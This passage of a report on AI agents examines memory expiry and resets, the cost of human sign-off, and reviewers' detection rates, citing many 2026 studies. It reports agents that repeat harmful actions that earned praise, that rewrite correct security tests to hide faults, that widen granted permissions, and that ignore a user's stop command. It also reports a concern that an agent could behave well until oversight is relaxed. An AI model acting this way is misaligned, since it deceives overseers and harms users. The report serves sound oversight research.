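An age limit of 90 days would keep the wrong billing note for another 65 days. Expiry by disuse might never remove it, because the assistant retrieves it each time the tests fail. Expiry by event would remove it on the day of the repair, if the system had recorded which service the note was about. Updating the note would preserve a record that the fault ended on 28 March, which could help if the fault came back.

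According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most agents handle forgetting crudely. They apply a fixed time limit, discard notes when storage runs out, or never forget. ChatGPT's newer memory, which revises dated facts as time passes, is an exception. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend that all stored memories have a time limit and be revocable, but they don't measure the drawbacks.

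### How ordinary experience weakens safety

Safety is a stronger reason to delete old notes than uselessness. Several experiments have found that the notes make agents less safe, although the model's weights stay the same.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B go through three rounds of software repairs and write down strategies that had worked. They then asked it for harmful code. With the stored strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. They call this "misevolution", meaning that an agent's self-improvement goes wrong in unintended ways.

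In a second experiment, seven models received a record of past actions and the feedback each had earned, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated whatever had earned good feedback in more than 60% of cases, even where it harmed the user or the company. Without memory, none of the seven did so in any case. Safety can also decline suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it shows why a fixed age limit can take effect too late.

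In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether harmless work alone has this effect. Agents built on seven models stored lessons only from benign tasks, such as using shopping sites and forums or doing chores in a simulated house. In one set-up the memory was complete before testing began, and in the other it kept growing. The agents retrieved three stored lessons for each new task. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks.

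With the completed memory, attack success rose for every model on every benchmark, by at least 1.8 percentage points. On BrowserART, which has 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the growing memory, attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Retrieving more lessons at a time raised attack success further, though each lesson was harmless. The lessons describe how to complete tasks but rarely cover when to refuse.

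Part of the increase reflects greater competence. Annotators examined cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, and attributed 18% to 39% of those in the household tests to formatting. The agent had previously failed because its output was malformed, and the stored lessons fixed that. In those cases, memory may have made the agent more capable without making it any less cautious.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test close to a reset. They removed the stored lessons and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount, to check that prompt length was not the cause of their results.

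| Model | Attack success before learning | With stored lessons | Lessons replaced by longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Removing the lessons restored nearly all the safety the agents had lost on BrowserART. This is expected, since the weights had not changed, and it is the best evidence that a reset can work. But the researchers did not report how many ordinary tasks the agents could still complete afterwards, so we cannot compare the safety regained with the usefulness lost.

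Newer models have the same weakness to very different degrees. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about this and kept them for 200 scenarios with much higher stakes. In one, a $1.2 million payment run was set to go to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in under 1% of runs without a note and about 80% with one. For Claude Opus 4.8 the rate rose from 1% to about 16%, and for Claude Fable 5 from about 1% to 5%. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failure, so these rates do not show how often agents take such unsafe actions in practice.

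Age limits would do little against such notes, because the notes cause harm immediately. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, agents repaired outdated software tests and later encountered correct tests that had caught a real security fault. After a single repair session, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 altered more than half of the correct tests so that they no longer revealed the fault. Expiry by event suits a permission given for one chore, because the permission ends with the chore, but nobody has tested this.

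All these results concern everyday failures. The agents became more willing to act, to please, or to take a shortcut that had worked before. None of the studies found an agent developing its own long-term aims, and a drop in refusals is weak evidence that an agent would develop them.

### Deletion compared with correction

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested deletion most directly, in *StateWise*. They gave a coding agent 150 tasks that each depended on one stored record, such as whether a code branch is protected against overwriting. They ran the tasks with the record correct, wrong or missing, and then with their own system, StateWise, which started from the wrong record and repaired it.

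| State of the record | Tasks done correctly and safely | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting a record known to be wrong raises the success rate and lowers the unsafe rate. But an age limit deletes old records whether or not they are wrong. If a share $p$ of the old records is wrong, keeping them all gives a success rate of $80.7 - 42p$ and an unsafe rate of $42.7p$, in percent. Deleting them all gives 45.3% and 9.3%. Deletion therefore reduces unsafe actions only if more than 22% of the old records are wrong, and improves success only if more than 84% are. If half are wrong, deletion lowers the success rate by 14.4 points and the unsafe rate by 12.1 points, or about 1.2 points of success lost for each point of unsafe actions removed. Real notes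 affect results less than these records do, because Peng and colleagues chose tasks that depended on the record.

Repair did much better, though StateWise does more than update a record. It identifies which records affect the planned action, checks them against the current system or asks the developer, then plans again and reviews the new plan. Simply telling the agent to check the current state and refresh its information gave 42.0% success, with unsafe actions in 15.3% of runs. The repairs also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, agents that repaired a record during the first task completed 92.7% of the later ones, while agents with no memory completed none.

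A model that repeatedly rewrites its notes to update them can make them less accurate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how errors gradually build up through repeated summarising, and proposes periodically checking the memory against an unaltered record. Notes can also be wrong when first written. In Liang and colleagues' audit, 93% of 599 notes about permissions were broader than what the user had said. Keeping the original makes it possible to correct such errors, and StateWise keeps the old record along with the evidence for changing it. However, an unaltered copy also preserves private facts that a user wants deleted.

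Expiry by event looks most promising for changes that software can easily detect, such as a new version number for a tool. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that had done a task with one version of a tool and then had to use a changed version. Across five such changes and six models, agents with outdated experience of their own succeeded 46% of the time, and that experience lowered their success rate by 54 percentage points. A system could drop or recheck the affected notes on the day the version number changes. When the researchers instead wrote the earlier history themselves and included a step that read back the result, agents succeeded 88% of the time because they copied that step. Tests that use invented histories like this can therefore make old experience look far less harmful than it is.

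### The price of starting again

A reset also deletes the notes that were right. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) measured the effect of losing saved notes in four kinds of long task. The researchers blanked the agent's files partway through, when its context window had been cleared and it had to rely on them. Success fell by 14.1 points on average, and by 29.4 in a shopping task. When the researchers instead replaced the notes with ones from an unrelated task, success fell by 11.5 points on average.

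Removing one item from an agent's memory can reduce its abilities much less than erasing everything. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world of blocks and wrote down what they discovered. One had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock. After the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, it built two towers on average instead of six, but it did as well as before on three other goals. If a company knows which notes are dangerous, it can apparently remove them and keep the rest.

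In other settings, even a full reset might hardly matter. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) compared runs with and without memory. With memory, the agent solved 17 to 20 tasks that it had failed without it, but failed 15 to 21 that it had solved. Two runs without memory differed from each other by about as much, with 18 tasks changing in each direction. Of the episodes in which a memory helped, 68% were on tasks that the agent solved every time without it.

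Short tests can miss a loss of usefulness that appears only in later tasks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a defence that protected an agent's memory and lowered its usefulness on current tasks by only 0.4 points, from 58.4% to 58.0%. On later tasks that relied on something carried over from earlier, usefulness fell from 53.3% to 40.7%.

The effect of forgetting also depends on when it happens. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested deleting parts of coding agents' working history during a task. This history is not long-term memory, but the results show how forgetting affects unfinished work. In one setting, an agent solved 69 tasks when deletion was delayed and 31 when it was immediate. Deleting whole past turns made one agent's runs 35% longer and another's 105% longer. A reset between jobs should therefore be less disruptive than one in the middle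 of a repair.

How often to reset depends on how fast the agent relearns. Suppose the maintenance assistant regains its knowledge at a steady rate over ten days. Each reset then loses the equivalent of five days of memory's benefit. Resetting every 30 days would lose about 17% of the total benefit, and resetting every 100 days would lose 5%.

### When deletion pays: an illustration

A simple model with invented numbers shows how to choose an expiry date. A note's benefit starts at 10 units a day and halves every 30 days, as the system it describes changes. Its expected harm is 1 unit a day throughout. After $t$ days the daily benefit is

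$$b(t) = 10 \times 2^{-t/30}$$

This exceeds 1 for $30\log_2 10 \approx 100$ days, so the note is worth keeping for that long. The benefit over the note's whole life is $300/\ln 2 \approx 433$ units.

| Day of deletion | Share of lifetime benefit given up | Benefit minus harm up to deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 186 |
| 60 | 25% | 265 |
| 100 | 10% | 290 |
| 200 | 1% | 229 |
| 365 | Almost none | 68 |

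Compared with keeping the note for a year, deleting it at 100 days gives up 43 units of benefit and avoids 265 units of harm, a ratio of lost benefit to avoided harm of 0.16. Deleting it at 30 days instead of 100 gives up another 173 units of benefit to avoid only 70 of harm, a ratio of about 2.5, even though the ratio for 30 days compared with a year still looks acceptable at 0.65.

If the harm from keeping a memory grows over time, deletion becomes worthwhile sooner. Suppose harm starts at 1 and rises by 1 every 30 days. Deletion then becomes worthwhile after about 55 days and gives up 28% of the memory's lifetime benefit. If harm instead doubles every 30 days, deletion becomes worthwhile after about 50 days and gives up 32%.

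A harm that starts very small but grows can be more dangerous than a constant one. If it begins at 0.1 units a day and doubles every 30 days, the best date to delete the note is still about day 100, as with constant harm. But if nobody deletes the note, the growing harm reaches about 460 units a day by day 365, while the constant harm is still 1. Someone who fears slow drift in an agent's values has something like this growing harm in mind, and it justifies a firm deadline even where the first months look harmless.

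Nobody has measured either curve for a single note. In Zhao and colleagues' results, attack success rose early and then levelled off, which looks more like constant harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that violations by office assistants and tool-using agents increased with the length of exposure. Changing the order of past tasks did not remove the effect, so the cause was the accumulated content. Both studies measured whole memories rather than single notes. If notes do harm mainly in combination, deleting one also makes the others safer, and the model understates the gain from deletion.

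### Lessons that should outlast the deadline

The model also assumes that notes become less useful over time, but some of the most valuable ones stay useful. Suppose the assistant once learned that a certain clean-up script deletes the company's archive. The warning matters about once a year, when it saves 1,000 units. Its expected benefit is 2.7 units a day, which is well above the daily harm of 1 and does not decline. Expiry by age would eventually remove the warning, and expiry by disuse would probably remove it within months because it is so rarely used.

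Lessons from failure seem especially worth keeping. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.5 notes from past failures, past successes, both or neither. Agents with only failure notes found more of the tools a task needed than agents with only success notes. Those with success notes made fewer unnecessary tool calls and finished in fewer turns. An agent that lost its failure notes would therefore still look efficient but miss more of the tools it needed.

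Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in lessons about safety, using a more realistic test that included 50 harmful tasks. Storing the agents' refusals largely limited the rise in attack success, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks they had completed. But the agents then refused more harmless requests too. Deleting old refusals would make an agent more willing to help but easier to misuse, so refusals and shortcuts should have different deletion rules.

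False warnings also persist, because an agent that wrongly concludes that a method always fails will never try it again and discover the mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* suggests retiring such conclusions after a set period if nothing has confirmed them. For a warning about an irreversible action, such as running a script that deletes an archive, setting a review date would be safer than deleting the warning, because testing whether it still holds could destroy the archive.

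A gentler alternative is to keep the notes but reduce their influence. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as reference only and to decide independently. Attack success in the coding test fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it recovered well under half of the lost safety.

### What a reset does not reach

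A reset returns an agent's memory to an earlier state but doesn't undo the changes the agent has made elsewhere. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with correct tests, the agents usually hid a fault by rewriting the test to expect the faulty result. One rewritten test required that a user with an unknown role be allowed to delete data. Erasing the agent's notes would leave that test in place. If an engineer later repaired the fault, the test would fail, and an agent with an empty memory might well assume the test was correct and undo the repair.

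Tools survive in the same way. Shao and colleagues had agents write small programs for one task and reuse them in another. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour, often because the program itself was vulnerable. According to Lin and colleagues, resetting an ordinary agent clears an attack, but an agent that modifies itself can carry the attack in its tools, workflow or weights. They tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source self-modifying agent. All 40 persisted through its learning process, and its security scanner blocked only one. A full reset of a self-modifying agent has to restore its tools, workflow and weights to the same date.

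Information also spreads outside the agent. In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen counts shared code and Slack workspaces as long-term memory because later copies of a model read them. The maintenance assistant may have explained the billing fault in a code comment, a handover document and a message to an engineer, who repeats the explanation in next month's instructions. All of these are outside the memory store, so a persuasive note of the kind Mallen fears could remain in any of them after a deletion from the store.

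A company could search its code and conversations for whatever the assistant wrote since a given date. This is practical for code, because version control records who changed each line, but hardly practical for conversations. Before a reset, the company should also save a copy of the old memory where the assistant can't read it. Otherwise the reset destroys the best record of why the assistant acted as it did, when an investigator may need it.

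These leftovers help keep resets practical, since an assistant that can reread the code comments and the handover document relearns quickly. They also weaken the protection, because anything that makes it easier for an agent to recover useful lessons from its surroundings also makes it easier to recover harmful ones.

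## How much time does human sign-off cost on a long task?

A reset cannot undo what an agent has already done outside its memory. Requiring human sign-off before an action can prevent damage that couldn't be repaired afterward. Its main drawback is the time it takes, because the agent sits idle while it waits and a person has to read what it has done. But sign-off can also save time if the reviewer catches an error before the agent spends a day on work that depends on it.

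### One migration, five ways to stop

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where an application pauses for permission, clarification or other input. Systems differ in what triggers the pause. Suppose the maintenance assistant has to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. It plans the work, writes conversion scripts, copies and tests the records, switches the live website to the new database and deletes the old one. The task takes 24 hours and 400 actions, such as running a command or editing a file.

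If an engineer has to approve every action, 400 approval prompts at a minute each take six hours and 40 minutes of their time, and the assistant stops whenever they are away. Most of the prompts are for harmless steps, such as listing the files in a folder.

If the engineer approves only the plan, they read a page or two at the start. They might notice that the assistant intends to delete the old database an hour after the switch, and tell it to wait a week. They can't catch mistakes that arise later, such as a script that cuts off surnames after 20 letters.

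Stopping at *fixed intervals*, say every eight hours, limits how much work such a mistake can spoil. But a dangerous step can fall between stops. If the assistant deletes the old database in hour 22, the stop at hour 16 may be too early for anyone to ask about the deletion, and by the stop at hour 24 it has already happened.

An assistant that stops before *irreversible steps* would stop twice in this migration, once before the switch, because customers' new orders will then exist only in the new database, and once before the deletion. These stops protect against permanent loss, but a mistake can waste a lot of work before anyone reviews it. The assistant could write the faulty script in hour 3 and not reach the switch until hour 20.

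The assistant can also stop when it is *uncertain*. It finds 300 customers with two different addresses and asks which to keep. It also asks about a doubtful date column, because it knows it tends to misread dates in the older code. It doesn't ask about the surnames, because it hasn't noticed that anything is wrong with them.

A company can combine these. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to undo, at moments of high uncertainty, and wherever an action affects people other than the person who delegated it. Shi and DiFranzo write that a stop after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late".

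Buyers often can't find out which kind of stop a product has. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers and technical documents about agents. Forty clearly showed which tools an agent could use, but only six clearly showed where its checkpoints were. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so typical documentation may well be less informative. Some agents may have stops that the documents don't mention.

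### Faster agents, same engineers

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's latest estimates, from November, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), these estimates show that the best models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

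These horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results where success depends on judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. An agent that can finish week-long benchmark tasks might therefore need its first check on a messy migration much sooner than the benchmark suggests.

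Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also points out that a horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Some agents do run for a day or more, and Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by OpenAI's Codex. But a faster model finishes the same task sooner without reducing the time an engineer needs to read the work and approve it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the new model took roughly 40 minutes per computer task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75. A half-hour wait for approval would lengthen the older model's task by 40% and the newer model's by 75%.

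### A few stops save time

A simple model shows how many stops are worth having. Suppose the assistant makes errors at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of finishing the 24-hour migration without one. If the work has $k$ equal stages, with a review after each, the chance that a given stage is error-free is $2^{-1/k}$, since $k$ of these multiplied together must give one half.

The reviewer always notices an error, and the assistant repeats the stage until it passes. On average this takes $2^{1/k}$ attempts. Each attempt consists of $24/k$ hours of work and $r$ hours for the review and the wait, so the expected time for all $k$ stages is

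$$k \times 2^{1/k}\left(\frac{24}{k} + r\right) = 2^{1/k}\,(24 + kr)$$

The table shows the result when each review and wait takes two hours.

| Stages | Hours of work | Hours of review and waiting | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 4.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 5.7 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 38.1 |
| 8 | 26.2 | 17.4 | 43.6 |
| 24 | 24.7 | 49.4 | 74.1 |

The migration finishes soonest when it is split into three stages with a review after each. With a single review at the end, the assistant has to redo the whole migration after any mistake, and on average it works 48 hours to produce 24 hours of good work. Adding two reviews saves about 14 hours. Beyond four stages, waiting time grows faster than repeated work shrinks, and a review after every hour of work makes the migration take three days.

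Whether sign-off adds time therefore depends on the baseline. With no review, the migration takes 24 hours and has a 50% chance of containing an error. Sign-off in three stages adds 13.8 hours and removes that risk, which is about 17 minutes for each percentage point. A company that would have checked the finished migration anyway, and repeated it if necessary, saves time by adding the two earlier stops. If those stops also prevent some harm along the way, the cost ratio is negative.

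### Changing the assumptions

*The wait.* Two hours is plausible on a weekday afternoon, but not on a Saturday night. The best number of stages falls as the wait grows:

| Review and wait | Best number of stages | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 or 9 | 28.4 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 37.8 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 56.6 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 96.0 |

An on-call engineer who answers within 15 minutes saves more than nine hours compared with the two-hour wait. Moving from four stages to three saves about 15 minutes. A company that wants to save time should therefore shorten its response times before debating the number of stops.

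If the agent does the same work four times as fast, in six hours, and reviews still take two hours, the best number of stages drops from three to two. The total time falls to 14.1 hours, so the migration finishes only 2.7 times as fast. Reviews and waiting now take up 40% of the total, up from 20%.

An agent that is more likely to succeed needs fewer stops for review. Once the chance of finishing without an error exceeds about 86%, a single review at the end is quickest. If the chance is only 10%, six or seven stages are best and the migration takes about 53 hours. Work that depends on judgment may take longer, both because the agent fails more often and because no automatic test can speed up the review. If the chance of success is 10% and each review takes eight hours, the best schedule has four stages and takes about 100 hours, so the company might do better to give that task to a person.

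*Constant error rate.* Many mistakes may come from misunderstanding the task at the start. Suppose such misunderstandings account for half of the error rate, so that the plan and the work that follows each have a 71% chance of being right. Three evenly spaced reviews then give an expected 38.3 hours. A review of the plan followed by two later reviews gives 36.1 hours, if writing the plan takes almost no time. If errors become more common as the work goes on, perhaps because the assistant loses track of earlier decisions, the later reviews should be closer together.

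The model assumes that the agent redoes a rejected stage from scratch, but a reviewer who explains what went wrong can often make that unnecessary. If each repair takes half as long as the original stage, splitting the task into two or three stages is still fastest, at just under 35 hours. But the task now takes 40 hours with a single final review, so the earlier reviews save about five hours instead of 14. The model also treats each attempt as independent of the last. In practice, an agent that misread the instructions may misread them the same way again, and some tasks are beyond it however often it tries.

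The times in the tables are too low because they are based on perfect review. Real reviewers miss errors, especially when they are tired of approving things, and the assistant then builds later stages on a faulty earlier one.

*Standing idle.* The assistant could start the next stage while the engineer reviews the last one. If the review succeeds, the work continues without a break. If it fails, the assistant throws away two hours of work and repeats the stage. The expected time becomes

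$$24 + (2^{1/k} - 1)(24 + kr) + r$$

With eight stages, this gives 29.6 hours, compared with 43.6 when the assistant waits. Frequent review then takes up little of the assistant's time, although the engineer must still do almost nine reviews on average. The assistant could also work on other repairs in its queue while it waits.

The assistant can safely work ahead of approval only if the company can discard the work. It can write the next script on a test copy before anyone has approved the last one, but it shouldn't delete the old database until someone has approved the deletion. So a company could let most reviews run alongside the work and make the assistant wait only before irreversible steps. The model also leaves out irreversible harm. It treats every error as lost hours, but extra hours can't restore customer records that the company has no copy of.

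### How people supervise coding agents

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve every action that runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to a lot of clicking, and people eventually pay less attention. Users approve 93% of the prompts, according to *the human in the loop illusion* in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. At that rate, they would refuse about 28 of the migration's 400 prompts.

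In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

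Other explanations could account for part of this. Manual approval is the default, so some users may just have taken time to change the setting, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People also supervised programs built on Anthropic's models less when the work was harder. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

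Claude Code also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in only 11%, so most of these stops look more like ordinary teamwork than safety checks. It is unknown whether they came at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

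Irreversible steps are rare enough that stopping for approval before each one is practical. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about three of the migration's 400 actions would be irreversible. Stopping for those takes far less time than stopping for all 400, but the system has to recognize which actions are irreversible.

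None of these figures shows that stopping improves the work. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes. To separate the effect of human help from the effect of the model, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks under different rules for stopping.

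Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the time model also supports it. The company would rather have people able to monitor an agent and intervene. That works when someone is at their desk, but much less well when a migration runs overnight.

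Automated checks could replace some routine approvals. Each check takes seconds, so an agent can pass hundreds without much delay. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Willison considers it better than constant requests for approval, but notes that in one test it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. A company could accept that failure rate for edits to a test copy and still want a person to approve the deletion of a database.

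### Earning fewer approvals

The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing agent risks sets out when a company may relax its approval requirements. It recommends starting with human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. The company can require fewer approvals as the agent proves reliable. Developers should base this on data about the agent's performance rather than fix its autonomy in advance. The report also cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits that users set.

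The guidance doesn't say how much reliability is enough. Suppose the assistant completes $n$ similar migrations without an error. If the runs are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. After 21 error-free runs this is about 87%, just above the level at which a single final review becomes quickest. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% of migrations go wrong, the company would need about 300 error-free runs. So a few weeks of error-free runs might justify dropping the intermediate reviews, but not the stop before the old database is deleted.

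The record also has to come from the same agent. A new model, new tools or several months of accumulated notes can all change how the assistant behaves, and a cautious company would then restore some of the stops. Success on one kind of task is also weak evidence about another, so twenty-one clean database migrations are a weak reason to let the assistant email customers unsupervised.

All of this concerns everyday failures. The companion report's controls are meant for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and the report does not cover agents that work exactly as built but pursue misaligned goals. Sign-off could still hinder such an agent, which would need someone's approval for any step the system recognizes as irreversible. But a rule that rewards good behavior with fewer checks would give the agent a reason to behave well until the checks are gone. A clean record is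 therefore much weaker evidence about this risk, and a company worried about it should keep the stops before irreversible steps however long the record grows. In the migration, the two stops would take about four hours in total, at two hours each.

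## How many bad actions do human reviewers catch?

Stopping the assistant for review before it deletes the old database protects the customer records only if the engineer notices when something is wrong. The estimates of waiting time were for a reviewer who always notices. To stop a bad action, a real engineer has to see it, understand what it will do, have time to check it and be able to refuse it.

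A reviewer who sees only a short summary can miss the action that matters. Suppose the assistant writes, "All 1.2 million customer records copied, all tests passed. May I delete the old database?" Every word is true, but the conversion script cut off surnames after 20 letters, and the tests only counted the records. Even an expert with plenty of time to review the message would probably approve the deletion.

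A prompt can also show a command without showing what it will do to the user's files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. Many people don't take the time to check. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

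A reviewer's refusal also has to stop the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Instructing the agent is therefore not enough, and the software that carries out its commands has to hold them until somebody approves.

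### Summaries that look convincing

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One participant, who ordered a pizza and side dishes, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

The researchers then gave 12 people finished tasks with different kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people who saw a flowchart of its steps recognised this 39% of the time. With a checklist of the user's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised it 65% of the time, but took about two minutes longer. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the results only suggest that the checklist helps people catch more errors.

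In a final study, an interface based on the checklist helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Detection rates in experiments

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine. Some volunteers saw a plain prompt, while others also saw evidence from the earlier steps.

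In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people programmed with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary work, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic tested whether people would block dangerous commands in Claude Code.

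| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A compromised agent | 8.6% |
| Anthropic's test, as reported by Hyrax | Dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Faults in code that passed its checks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 60% |
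| Hossain and colleagues, best evidence | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 76% |

These rates are not comparable. Li and colleagues did not warn people to expect an attack, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to approve or deny requests. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as going too far, and 30 of 34 people approved it. Excluding that call, people who were asked to approve every step blocked 68% of the actions that went too far. But in every experiment people missed a substantial share of the bad actions, often without knowing it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who left a fault in place rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

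People who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, so this doesn't show that those who missed the fault would have found it with five more minutes of looking. Skill also mattered, with advanced programmers resolving 57% of the faults and beginners 17%.

Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with automatic review as the default on several plans. Anthropic sells the agent, so an outside test would be useful.

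### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer gets too many requests. The simulation used 125 coding actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard program gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a person. Up to a capacity of $C$ reviews, the person catches every dangerous action. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. For review number $\ell$, it is

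$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half the dangerous actions by the 50th review and one in five from the 65th.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through | If the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a reviewer capacity of 25, referring all 125 actions instead of 80 adds 45 reviews and lets more danger through. However, this result follows almost directly from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The labels are also one author's judgment. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, from cautious to pragmatic, the majority label matched the author's only 74% of the time.

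The model also assumes that the reviewer never rests. If the engineer recovered fully after every 25 reviews, the model would predict that they catch everything in five sittings, which is too optimistic because real reviewers miss a lot even when they are fresh. In Anthropic's test, according to Hyrax, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Preventing that decline would recover only about 12 percentage points, and people would still miss about 83% of the commands.

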